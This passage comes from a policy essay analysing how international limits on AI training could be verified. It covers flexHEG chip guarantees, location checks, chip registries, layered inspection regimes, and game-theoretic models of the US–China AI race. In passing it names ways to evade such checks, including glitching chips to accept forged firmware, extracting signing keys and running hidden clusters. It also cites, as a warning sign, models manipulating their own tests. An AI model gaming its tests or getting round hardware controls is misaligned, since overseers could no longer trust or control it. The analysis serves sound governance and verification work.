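Petrie and Aarne suggest that the device should add no more than 1 or 2 per cent to costs in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent if regulators require it, or 20 per cent if political leaders strongly support it. They offer these figures as targets and do not estimate the device's price.

Their figures for lost performance concern encryption. Encrypting all traffic between an NVIDIA H100 chip and the wider network would take about 0.5 per cent of the chip's computing power. Encrypting the much faster links between neighbouring chips would take 3 per cent, and encrypting all traffic to and from memory would take 11 per cent. These are rough calculations, and dedicated circuits could take over some of the work. Ansari regards it as an open engineering question how much performance a chip would lose if all its data passed through a guarantee processor.

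Petrie and Aarne estimate that an outside development project would cost $10m to $100m. Their estimates for its parts add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not including the work of combining them into a working system. If the parts fit existing chips easily, deployment could begin within two to four years. If chip makers have to build them into new products, the redesign might take one to four years, and older chips would remain useful for frontier training for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years.

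The April 2025 report aimed for flexHEGs to be ready by 2027, in time for the huge data centres companies were planning. If chip makers had started work that month, the longer route would have ended between late 2028 and early 2033.

Owners of installed chips have simpler options. They could add seals and cameras, which Petrie and Aarne think a small team could adapt from nuclear inspection within one to three years. Attestation software could produce signed records of what the chips ran, though the owner could always run other software without it. New firmware could make a chip stop unless it received regular licences. This would need the manufacturer's help, and an attacker with physical access might get the chip to accept forged firmware by disturbing its voltage while it checks the signature.

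Scher and Thiergart favour another retrofit, which limits the connections between chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else. The group could still send text answers to users, but it couldn't exchange data fast enough to take part efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the company's code. The limit wouldn't restrict what the 128 chips did among themselves.

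### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms exist at least as working prototypes. "Near-term" ones need engineering but no fundamental research. Mechanisms that "require R&D" are plausible but lack working prototypes, and "speculative" ones are only concepts. The table gives the ratings for five ways of monitoring computation.

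| Mechanism | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Currently deployable | Miss privately owned data centres |
| Software that recognises AI training from a cluster's activity | Currently deployable with cooperative operators, near-term against cheats | No systematic tests against disguised work |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | Customers can split work between companies |
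| Monitoring of electricity use | Currently deployable for rough detection, near-term for identifying AI | Other heavy computing looks similar |
| Counting operations on the chip, including flexHEG | Requires R&D | No working prototype |

Software in the second row has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but in tests where nobody was trying to hide the training. Ansari finds that the mechanisms an international treaty would need most are the least mature. These include on-chip counting, cryptographic proof of training and enforcement in hardware.

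Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip counting, and 4 more years to get it into enough data centres. This is close to Petrie and Aarne's longer estimate. Scher and Thiergart's figure of under two years covers only the design and testing of one version that could be added to existing chips, so it is less optimistic than it seems. All these estimates depend on a few companies continuing to dominate chip production, and Ansari warns that their dominance may end before the hardware is ready.

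One alternative to flexHEG would scatter about 10,000 off-switches across the chip. Each would block part of the chip's logic unless it received a valid licence, and together they would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. An attacker would have to defeat thousands of switches instead of one guarantee processor, but no single enclosure would protect the switches.

### Location checks and American law

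American lawmakers have concentrated on the simpler question of where each chip is. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers send them through other countries. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, reports an estimate that about 140,000 reached China illegally in 2024. If each had a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and ran at 40 per cent of it, together they could perform about 1.8 × 10²⁷ operations a year, enough for 17 training runs of 10²⁶ operations each.

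Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a House version six days later. The bill would require location checks on advanced chips subject to export controls. The Greek news article *Μπορεί η «επαλήθευση τοποθεσίας» να σταματήσει το λαθρεμπόριο στα τσιπ Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης;* (Liberal.gr) explains that the bill does not prescribe a method, but that some experts prefer timed signals to GPS, whose signals are easy to fake and often cannot get through the walls of a data centre.

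In a timed check, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from within 1,500 kilometres. A smuggler can delay the reply, but this only makes the chip seem further away. The chip also signs the reply with its private key. Scher and Thiergart identify that key as the main weak point, because anyone who extracted it could answer from a computer in a permitted country.

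Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, objects that a chip's location reveals little about how it is used. A chip in Singapore might serve an American cloud company or an intermediary with ties to China. This is a good objection, and location checks would need to be combined with identity checks on customers. Hoefer also warns that smugglers could route a chip's signals through other computers. This would defeat a simple location report, but in a timed check the detour would only add to the delay. Finally, he objects that honest companies would bear most of the cost.

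Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act in 2026. The bill would also require chip makers to report credible signs of smuggling. The Senate has passed another bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, and sent it to the House. The news report *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* says this bill would give whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines resulting from their information and protect them from employer retaliation.

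The Trump administration has also worked on a new export rule, which was still a draft when Gamereactor described it in *U.S legislation to force foreign investment when purchasing AI chips*. Companies that ordered 200,000 chips or more would have to let American officials visit the sites. Small buyers could go without a licence if the manufacturer monitored the chips and prevented their owners from linking them into clusters.

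All these measures would let one government check chips in other countries, and China has objected. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and pointed to American calls for tracking functions. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or kill switches. An outside government cannot easily distinguish a location check controlled by an American company from a first step towards remote control.

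In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the third part of the flexHEG report, Aarne and Petrie (2025) take such fears seriously. They cite suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. One of their answers, similar to the duplicate network recorders that Harack and colleagues propose, is for each rival bloc to make its own guarantee processor. The chip would lock if the two processors disagreed, so either bloc could lock it by making its own processor disagree. Duplicating the parts might raise the extra cost from 5 to 10 per cent.

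Each bloc could also build the enclosures for the other's chips, since it would want those enclosures to be strong. Aarne and Petrie do not recommend this for the guarantee processor, because a hidden flaw might let one bloc restrict the other's chips.

### Finding undeclared chips

A cheat who can't defeat a flexHEG may be able to use chips without one. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of relying on finding secret data centres. Hidden buildings may be hard to detect, and developers are learning to spread one training run over several sites, but the chips come from a small number of factories.

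Aarne and Petrie propose an international registry of chip factories, AI chips and large data centres. Monitors would record each chip as it left the factory, and sales records would show where it went. Inspectors would then count the chips at each data centre and install cameras to make sure none left. Chips made before the registry existed are a harder problem, because their records would depend largely on what their owners declared.

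Even a registry that listed 99.9 per cent of frontier AI chips could miss enough of them for a violation. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million such chips worldwide, so roughly 20,000 would be unlisted. At the rate assumed earlier, 10,000 chips would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, more than the limit in the example. A single cheat who had all the missing chips could therefore complete two forbidden runs a year. The missing chips would be much less dangerous if they were scattered among hundreds of small owners.

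A secret cluster of 10,000 chips, each using up to 1.2 kilowatts, could draw 12 megawatts before cooling, about as much as 10,000 American homes. Utility records might show the load, satellite photographs the construction, and infrared cameras the heat. But Ansari notes that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulations or other heavy computing, and that no published study gives a false-alarm rate. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) also conclude, in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, that power measurements alone only weakly constrain the amount of hidden computation inside declared data centres.

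People are another source of evidence. Someone has to buy, install and maintain the chips, and any of these people might talk. The American whistleblower bill would pay for information about smuggling, which could be the earliest sign of a secret cluster. Whistleblowing works less well where a state controls the whole project and can punish a worker's family.

The parties also have to decide which chips the rules cover. Aarne and Petrie think the parties could probably exempt the graphics chips in home computers. Scher and Thiergart warn that spreading training over several sites might let groups of about 5,000 AI chips take part in one large run. A regime that ignored small data centres could then miss such a run, so inspectors may have to visit many more places.

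### What a fixed limit measures

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Companies rarely publish their totals, so comparisons depend on outside estimates. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4 (2025). A limit of 10²⁶ would therefore have ruled out at least one model already released.

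A secret cluster of 10,000 chips could break that limit within a year, but it would need about four years to match the estimate for Grok 4. A cluster of 40,000 chips could match that estimate in one year. Inspectors who want to stop rivals from reaching the frontier can therefore tolerate more chips missing from the registry than inspectors who have to enforce the limit exactly.

Better algorithms reduce the computation that a given ability requires. Suppose they halve it every year. After three years, abilities that once took 10²⁶ operations to train would take 1.25 × 10²⁵, which 1,000 chips could perform in a year. Everyone could then obey the limit and still train models as capable as those it had ruled out. To keep up, the parties would have to keep lowering the limit and looking for smaller clusters.

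Regulators also face pressure to raise the threshold. Ansari reports that training computation for frontier models has doubled about every six months, and cites a recommendation to raise the European threshold to 10²⁶. A higher threshold would spare ordinary models from extra duties, but it would also allow dangerous models that developers had learned to train with less computation. On flexHEG chips, the parties could change the threshold with a signed update, though this would not affect chips outside the registry. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a change within an agreed range might need fewer signatures than a new rule.

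### Six layers of checking

Baker and colleagues do not expect any single mechanism to be good enough in practice. They propose six layers of verification, which they call "largely independent". Each layer should be able to verify compliance by itself once it is fully developed. The second layer includes flexHEG.

| Layer | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Record what the chips run | Verifiers may distrust the supplier |
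| Network taps | Compare data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Help check whether declared work accounts for all the computing | Analysis probably needs a separate trusted cluster |
| Whistleblower programmes | Let staff report violations | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Look for inconsistent accounts | Accomplices may lie well |
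| National intelligence | Uses informants, hacking and intercepted signals | Other countries find it hard to confirm |

The last three need little new technology and could start first. Satellite images and public information would supplement all six, but Baker and colleagues consider these two sources less robust.

As with Harack and colleagues' two mechanisms, the layers help most if they fail for different reasons. If three layers each miss a violation 30 per cent of the time and their failures are independent, all three miss it only 2.7 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If the same trick defeats all three, they can all miss it up to 30 per cent of the time, and at that rate the second and third layers add nothing.

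Real layers would probably be only partly independent. Suppose each layer misses 30 per cent of violations overall, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the cheat has found a way to defeat every layer, and the layers otherwise fail independently. Three such layers would miss about 11 per cent of violations, four times as many as three fully independent layers. Six would still miss about 10 per cent. Adding layers hardly helps once most of the remaining risk comes from a weakness they all share.

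The three hardware layers share an obvious weakness, which is that they could all miss an undeclared building full of unregistered chips. Baker and colleagues give each layer its own way of looking for hidden data centres, but taps and sensors work only where someone has installed them, and an old or altered chip may send no signed record. Whistleblower programmes and interviews may also fail together, because both depend on somebody involved being willing to talk or unable to lie. Intelligence agencies and factory records have different weaknesses, which makes them especially useful for finding hidden chips. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that many of the technologies they describe have yet to be built or stress-tested, so nobody can yet replace the 30 and 10 per cent in these examples with measured figures.

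## The argument that checkable control makes cooperation rational

Better checks on AI chips and data centres are useful only if they change what rivals decide to do. People who favour a checkable regime expect that they would, because a government that can see its rival holding back has less reason to race. Their argument has six premises:

1. The main players would rather all hold back than all race.
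2. They race because each doubts that the others would hold back.
3. A regime that every party can check would remove enough of that doubt.
4. The regime would not cost the parties too much in exposed secrets and lost benefits.
5. It would reveal violations early enough for the other parties to respond.
6. Governments and engineers could put it in place in time.

If all six are true, a self-interested player does best by keeping to the agreement, even if it distrusts everyone else who signed.

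### Two kinds of race

Rivals can all prefer restraint and still have good reason to race. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay, gives the example of two countries deciding whether to build nuclear weapons. Building them lowers a country's payoff by 1, and a country that has them alone can take 2 from the other. If neither builds, both get 0. If both build, both get −1. If only one builds, it gets 1 and the other gets −2. Each country therefore does better by building, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither built than if both did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and better information would not change the outcome, because a country that was certain of its rival's restraint would still build.

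In a stag hunt, by contrast, two hunters can catch a stag together, which gives each of them meat worth 3, or each can catch a hare alone, worth 2. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Each hunter does best by making the same choice as the other, so both hunting the stag and both hunting hares are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither hunter can gain by changing its choice alone. A hunter should go for the stag if the other is more than two-thirds likely to come, so reassurance can change what happens.

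The argument for checkable control works best if the AI race is a stag hunt.

### ARIA's model

An appendix to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024) contains a model of the race between two players. Each chooses either "safe design", which means using very powerful AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees for some years, or "mainstream" development without that restriction. Winning the race with mainstream AI is worth 1 if there is no accident. An accident is worth 0 to everybody. The other inputs are:

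- Mainstream AI causes an accident with probability 50 per cent, and safe design with probability 0.6 per cent.
- A player who chooses safe design alone has a 5 per cent chance of winning the race.
- The loser keeps 10 per cent of the value if the winner used mainstream AI, but 99 per cent if the winner used safe design.
- Safe design earns 16.9 per cent of normal returns for ten years and full returns afterwards.

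With future returns discounted at 5.33 per cent a year, about 59.5 per cent of the total value comes after the first ten years. Safe design keeps all of that later value and 16.9 per cent of the value from the first ten years, or about 66 per cent of the total.

If both players choose mainstream, each has an even chance of winning, so the average payoff without an accident is 0.55. An accident happens half the time, which reduces the average payoff to about 0.28. A player who chooses mainstream against a safe rival wins 95 per cent of the time and avoids an accident in half of those cases. Including the small chance of losing, that player's average payoff is about 0.51. The table shows all four payoffs.

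| | Other player chooses safe design | Other player chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| You choose safe design | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| You choose mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

This game is a stag hunt, so each player does best by matching the other's choice. A player whose counterpart chooses safe design gets a payoff of 0.66 from safe design and 0.51 from mainstream. If the counterpart chooses mainstream, the payoffs are 0.08 and 0.28.

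The thesis does not calculate how confident a player has to be in the other, but the payoffs imply an answer. If q is the probability that the other player chooses safe design, then safe design pays when

0.66q + 0.08(1 − q) > 0.51q + 0.28(1 − q)

This simplifies to 0.15q > 0.20(1 − q), so q must be above about 57 per cent. A player who thinks its rival is as likely as not to hold back should race. (This threshold and the others derived from the model in this section are recalculations from the thesis's inputs, using unrounded payoffs. ARIA did not publish them.)

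The result also depends on how long restraint lasts and what share of normal returns players earn during it. Dalrymple's revised version of the thesis charts these two quantities. On the chart, safe design as perceived at the time requires 30 years of research with 3 per cent of normal returns. This is a "deadlock" in the model, because each player prefers both racing to both holding back. Dalrymple hoped that a successful programme would change the perceived figures to 13 years and 6 per cent. That would barely make the game a stag hunt, and a player would need to be about 87 per cent confident that its rival would hold back before doing the same.

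The thesis also states a more general target, that restraint should last less than 15 years and allow more than 5 per cent of unconstrained AI's value. At exactly 15 years and 5 per cent, the model gives a prisoner's dilemma. Restraint would have to end about a year sooner for the model to give a stag hunt.

### How the accident risk changes the game

The 50 per cent accident risk is an assumption that the thesis calls "minimally confident", meaning that it favours neither outcome. The next table changes only this input.

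| Player's estimate of mainstream accident risk | Game that player faces | Confidence in the rival needed for safe design |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Prisoner's dilemma | No level is enough |
| 40% | Stag hunt | 82% |
| 50% | Stag hunt | 57% |
| 70% | Stag hunt | 23% |
| 95% | Safe design is best whatever the rival does | None |

The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when the risk of an accident reaches about 34 per cent, and safe design becomes the best choice in every case at about 93 per cent. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent may find it alarming but still faces a prisoner's dilemma.

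Discounting the future less greatly lowers the first of these boundaries. The thesis includes a chart of accident risk that uses a discount rate of 1 per cent a year instead of 5.33. At that rate, ten years of restraint sacrifices much less value, and the game becomes a stag hunt at an accident risk of about 9 per cent. The higher rate is the American central bank's interest rate at the time, which the thesis uses to represent how large investors value time. A government might reasonably use a lower rate for a decision about national survival, although a leader facing an election in two years might use a higher one.

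### When the players disagree

In ARIA's model, both players have the same estimate of the accident risk. Suppose instead that a worried government puts it at 50 per cent and an optimistic one at 20 per cent. By the optimist's own estimate, if the other government holds back, it gets 0.79 by racing and 0.66 by holding back. If the other races, it gets 0.44 by racing and 0.11 by holding back. It therefore races whatever the other does. The worried government can work this out, and it races too, because it then expects 0.28 from racing and 0.08 from holding back. Both race, although both would prefer mutual restraint.

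Perfect verification alone would not solve this, because it would only show the worried government that its rival had broken the agreement. The optimist gains about 0.14 by racing while the other holds back, so to hold back too, it must expect a penalty larger than that. If the regime catches only half of all violations, the penalty must be about twice as large.

One possible penalty for cheating is the end of the agreement. If the worried government caught the optimist, it would resume its own development and the two would return to an even race. An optimist that cheats would then get 0.44 if caught and 0.79 if not caught, so it does better by complying if the chance of being caught is above about 39 per cent. The threat is credible because the worried government would want to resume anyway.

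The two governments could also accept controls that make violation impossible, such as chips that block forbidden training. The optimist has good reason to agree, because it prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race. Its only reasons to race are to avoid being bound while the other is free, or to be free while the other is bound. So players in a prisoner's dilemma need enforcement in addition to the assurance about each other that players in a stag hunt need.

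Smaller disagreements also matter. If the optimist's estimate is 40 per cent, it still faces a stag hunt, but it needs 82 per cent confidence to cooperate, while the worried government needs only 57 per cent. The worried government then has to consider whether the evidence will satisfy its rival as well as itself.

### Two other assumptions

The model assumes that safe design benefits both players almost equally, whichever of them achieves it first. Dalrymple's reason is that a safe design, as he defines it, would be multilateral. This assumption matters even if there is no accident risk. Both players in the model would then still prefer mutual restraint, worth 0.66 to each, to a race worth 0.55 on average, because the loser of a race gets so little.

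If the loser under safe design kept only 10 per cent, as it does under mainstream development, mutual restraint would be worth about 0.36 and racing alone about 0.48. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma even at an accident risk of 50 per cent. It remains a stag hunt only if the loser keeps at least about half of what the winner gets. Chips and inspectors cannot establish that by counting operations. It requires an agreement to share the benefits and confidence that the winner will honour it.

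The value of coming second in an unrestricted race matters less. A Lawfare essay warns that second place could mean annihilation in a war against an opponent with unassailable military dominance. But treating defeat as no better than an accident raises the confidence a player needs only from 57 to 59 per cent.

More players make cooperation harder. Suppose a player has five rivals who decide independently, and any one of them could spoil the agreement. To be 57 per cent confident that all of them will cooperate, the player needs about 89 per cent confidence in each, or about 94 per cent if it has nine rivals. A regime could start with the two or three players that have enough chips to matter, but it would then have to keep everyone else from catching up.

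### Whether rivals prefer restraint

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that states deciding whether to race to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, face a stag hunt, which it calls a "trust dilemma". A race could provoke a war between the United States and its adversaries, and the paper concludes that racing would threaten the national security of the states that took part. Informed and rational states would therefore race only if they believed that others would. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

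Some evidence suggests that governments and developers worry about the same things. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* compares safety frameworks from China, the United Arab Emirates and the European Union, and finds a shared view that someone should test models for the same few extreme dangers before release. For example, a Chinese framework from the Shanghai AI Lab and the research group Concordia AI requires such tests.

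*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion by treating the race as a prisoner's dilemma. It defines a country's security as

own capability − ψ × rival's capability

where ψ measures how strongly the two compete. Suppose ψ is 1 and both countries have a capability of 10. If one slows down for safety and reaches only 8, its security falls from 0 to −2. The other country faces the same choice, so neither slows down.

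The formula has no term for an accident, so racing always looks better. The paper justifies this omission on the grounds that countries feel the danger of strategic defeat immediately, while the danger from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) lies in the future. Some leaders may well think this way. President Trump has repeatedly said that the nation that leads on AI "wins", according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). His adviser David Sacks said that China had already rejected slowing down.

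*The Manhattan Trap* may be right about what informed states would want, but governments have to act on what they believe now. A government that requires tests for dangerous abilities clearly thinks accidents are possible, but it may not put the risk above 34 per cent, or above 9 per cent if it is patient. The shared frameworks are therefore good evidence that governments are concerned, but only weak evidence that they are in a stag hunt. New evidence about the risk could do more to change which game they are in than any new means of verification.

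### Whether doubt is what stops them

Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, describe an "assurance dilemma" in which two adversaries may find an agreement that benefits both, but neither knows whether the other will keep its word. They quote an interview in which Vice President JD Vance was asked whether the United States would consider a pause if the risks became intolerable. He said he did not know, because China might not pause too. An article in China-US Focus calls the erosion of trust the most immediate constraint on cooperation.

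Countries may also race because they want to be ahead. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. There is evidence for that suspicion. When Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower AI development in September 2026, he also wanted to keep American restrictions on chip sales to China. The state-run *Global Times* called his proposals a "Cold War playbook".

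If the rules were written to preserve an American lead, this objection would remain even if China could confirm every detail of American compliance, because China would still know that it was going to lose.

Yuyuan Tantian also posted that substantive talks could begin only after the United States had shown that safety rules were equally effective for its own companies. This is a demand for both fairness and evidence, and verification could supply the evidence. So doubt is an obstacle, but probably not the only one.

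Some restraint may be possible without resolving the doubt. The Korea Times article argues that American AI companies face the fiercest pressure from one another. Domestic law could reduce that pressure. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests starting with domestic rules and later widening them into international coordination. Slowing American companies would also slow China to some extent, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. An earlier plan from the project put international coordination first.

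In ARIA's model, the proposal amounts to raising a lone safe player's chance above 5 per cent. If the American lead is large enough, or the Chinese effort depends on it heavily enough, the United States gives up less by moving first. This may not reassure a government that believes its lead is only a few months.

### How much doubt a regime has to remove

David Sacks contrasted AI with the nuclear agreements of the Cold War, saying of China that "we don't have trust and we can't verify". Shlomit Wagman, a former chair of the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, agrees with both points but still thinks a pact is possible. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) writes that perfect verification is impossible. She aims to make cheating detectable enough, and damaging enough to the cheater, that a state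 complies out of self-interest.

A calculation shows what "detectable enough" could mean. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its rival is complying. The regime never accuses an honest party, and it catches a cheat with probability d. After a clean inspection, the chance that the rival is complying rises to

0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × (1 − d))

If d is 50 per cent, the result is 46 per cent, and the government should still race. If d is 80 per cent, the result is 68 per cent, which is above the model's threshold of 57 per cent. To reach that threshold, the regime has to catch about two-thirds of cheats. For a more suspicious government, which starts at 10 per cent, it has to catch about 92 per cent.

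Sacks therefore asks for more than the argument requires, at least in a stag hunt. But d has to account for violations at undeclared sites. If a cheat has a 40 per cent chance of working entirely beyond the regime's reach, then however good the cryptography is at declared sites, d can be at most 60 per cent, which is too low for the government that starts at 30 per cent.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes to raise d with people instead of new hardware. Under "whole-lab inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could question staff, examine equipment, and read but not alter company messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. Companies already keep many of these records for their own purposes, and inspectors could use AI systems to search them. To detect undeclared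 projects, the proposal relies on chip makers' production and sales records, satellite images and electricity data.

People with this much access could check rules that can't be checked through chips. For example, they could see whether a company was using AI agents to design the next model, or which abilities it was training into a model, neither of which can be learned by counting operations. Their reports would also depend much less on the security of chips that a state might tamper with. Secret projects are still the weak point, since their managers would not invite anyone in. According to the proposal, chip production is too concentrated to hide, but that is a better answer for future chips than for the millions already sold.

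### What the parties have to give up

ARIA's model leaves out some drawbacks of inspection, such as exposed secrets. Suppose each player who chooses safe design loses an amount c this way. At an accident risk of 50 per cent, the payoff from mutual restraint is about 0.15 higher than the payoff from racing alone, so if c is larger than 0.15, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

Even a smaller c makes cooperation harder. The confidence that a player needs in its rival rises from 57 to about 71 per cent if c is 0.05, and to about 86 per cent if c is 0.10. More intrusive inspections may give a government more confidence in its rival, but they also raise how much it needs.

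Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse propose keeping c low with flexHEGs, which could check that the rules are followed without sending a rival any details of what a chip is doing. Most of that hardware does not yet exist.

Whole-lab inspection needs no new hardware, but c is much larger. AI Frontiers replies that a company's secrets already leak. Staff move between firms and publish research, and foreign governments can bribe employees or break into computers. A country that tried to race ahead in secret would soon find its rival using the same ideas.

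This reply is only partly convincing. Even if a determined state can steal most secrets, theft takes time and sometimes fails, and a government can punish it. According to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, three American agencies formally accused six Chinese firms in September 2026 of "malicious campaigns" to copy the output of American models. A government that publicly makes this accusation is unlikely to let Chinese officials read the code of the American companies involved, unless it comes to fear something else much more.

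Restraint also means giving up some of AI's benefits. The model's figure of 16.9 per cent of normal returns covers this loss, but the figure is a hope about what a successful research programme could achieve. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse suggest that states agreeing not to build frontier models could receive subsidised access to them. This could also provide the sharing that the stag hunt requires, if countries without their own models believed the access would continue.

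### Whether the warning comes early enough

Nuclear inspectors can plan their visits around a country's "breakout time", the time it would need to make enough material for a weapon. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out that nobody can calculate an equivalent for AI, because new abilities can appear unexpectedly and the relation between computation and performance is poorly understood. Without that estimate, inspectors would not know how often to visit.

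Late detection also weakens the threat to resume the race. The optimistic government in the earlier example complied if its chance of being caught was above 39 per cent, but that figure assumed the resumed race would be even. If cheating gives the government a head start that raises its chance of winning to 70 per cent, the regime has to catch it about 65 per cent of the time. If that chance of winning is 80 per cent, the threat no longer deters the government, because being caught is as good for it as complying. Gan's argument about pauses also suggests that a cheat's head start could grow faster the longer an agreement lasts.

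Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse conclude that a regime must prevent violations, because no penalty would help after a catastrophe. Wherever FlexHEGs were installed, the other parties would not need to respond to violations in time, but they would still have to quickly detect anyone who cheated using older chips.

Wagman proposes that the parties agree beforehand on warning signs that a dangerous ability is approaching, and on which kinds of development would slow or pause when those signs appeared. Her examples include a sharp rise in the share of AI research that AI systems do themselves, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests, and unusual growth in chip use. She thinks governments could agree on these conditional slowdowns more easily than on a permanent limit on the pace of development. Her approach also avoids disputes about privacy, censorship and military use,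 on which she expects no agreement soon. In a May article, Wagman (2026) had already called for binding commitments before a catastrophe instead of after one.

Brakes of this kind give the other parties more time because they apply before anyone has the dangerous ability. But the indicators are harder to check than a count of operations. An outsider can estimate a rival's chip use from its electricity supply, but not how much of its research is done by AI, and the rival has an incentive to measure that share in a way that favors itself. Wagman's pact would therefore need either inspectors inside the companies or a narrower list of indicators.

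### Whether there is time

In the original ARIA thesis, a scientific consensus would come first. If researchers showed that AI with quantitative guarantees was feasible and profitable, players would see that the race was a stag hunt, and this would enable "a new, cooperative Nash equilibrium". The programme was meant to change what governments believed about the game and to supply some of the tools.

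AI advanced faster than this plan allowed for. In November 2025, Dalrymple told ARIA that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. In the May 2026 thesis, Ammann judged that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely, and shifted the programme towards making society more resilient.

Less than a year earlier, Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse had argued that a global race was not inevitable. The two positions are compatible. The 2025 essay, which Ammann wrote in an independent capacity, is about tools that would give governments more options, while the thesis is a forecast about one kind of agreement by a certain time. Her forecast counts against the last premise of the argument, although she has strong reason to want that premise to be true. She has not concluded that rivals could never cooperate or that verification cannot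 work.

Resilience has a mixed effect on the game. Suppose that better defences reduce the accident risk from mainstream AI from 50 to 30 per cent. Everyone would be safer in a race, but racing alone would be worth about 0.70, more than the 0.66 from mutual restraint, so the stag hunt would become a prisoner's dilemma. Better defences might also shorten the period of restraint, since Dalrymple wanted it to last only until society could withstand dangerous AI. If that period fell from ten years to eight, the game would be a stag hunt again. ARIA's new direction is sensible if nobody expects an agreement soon, because it helps whether or not anyone cooperates, but it may make an agreement slightly harder to reach.

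The hardware estimates are not much more encouraging. If chip makers have to build flexHEGs into new products, Petrie and Aarne's figures imply a wait of roughly four to eight years. Inspectors could start work much sooner, which is the main attraction of the AI Frontiers proposal.

### Political will or better tools

AI Frontiers calls technical difficulty an excuse. If the United States and China wanted a slowdown, it argues, they could begin with human inspectors, much as American and Russian inspectors counted each other's nuclear warheads by hand, and use the time gained to develop better tools. It cites a July 2026 statement in which over a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. The article predicts that political will would appear quickly if AI caused mass unemployment or helped terrorists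 obtain weapons of mass destruction. If either country refused inspections, the other could still slow it down through export controls, sabotage or cyberattacks.

That last suggestion fits badly with the rest. A country that expects sabotage has a strong reason to hide its data centres, and hidden data centres make every other form of checking harder. Sabotage also risks war, which *The Manhattan Trap* counts among the main reasons not to race.

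The claim about political will is stronger, and the model helps to explain why. What AI Frontiers calls political will is largely a high estimate of the accident risk. If a government puts that risk at 70 per cent, mutual restraint beats racing alone by about 0.34, more than twice the margin at 50 per cent. The government could then let rival inspectors read its companies' code and still prefer the agreement. At 40 per cent the margin is only about 0.05, and almost any loss of secrets would outweigh it.

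Better tools would make an agreement worthwhile at a lower estimate of the danger, because they provide the same confidence while exposing fewer secrets. The two camps therefore disagree less about verification than about whether tools that moderately worried governments could accept will arrive before events frighten those governments into accepting the tools they have. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse advocate investing in the tools now, which makes sense under either forecast. A government that waits for a shock may become willing to accept almost any inspection only after a rival's head start has made inspection pointless.

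## What arms control shows about verification and agreement

People who want governments to fund AI verification before agreeing to a treaty often point to nuclear arms control. Amodo's online essay *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* credits verification technologies with enabling "extraordinary international coordination" on nuclear development. If that is right, better tools might help bring about an agreement on AI. But states may have worked out how to check each other only after deciding they wanted a treaty.

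### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that arms control deals are rare because inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating may also see things that would help their own side in a war. Weapons are expensive, so two rivals should both gain from a deal that keeps the balance of power between them at a lower cost. Fear of cheating does not explain why such deals are rare, since a state could reassure its rival by letting inspectors go wherever they liked.

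In the model, one state can secretly invest in weapons, which costs money and may not succeed. Its rival can offer a peaceful settlement or do something costly, such as attacking or building more weapons itself. The first state decides whether to admit inspectors. If it refuses, the rival has to rely on its own intelligence gathering. Under an arms deal, the rival offers better terms as long as it detects no cheating.

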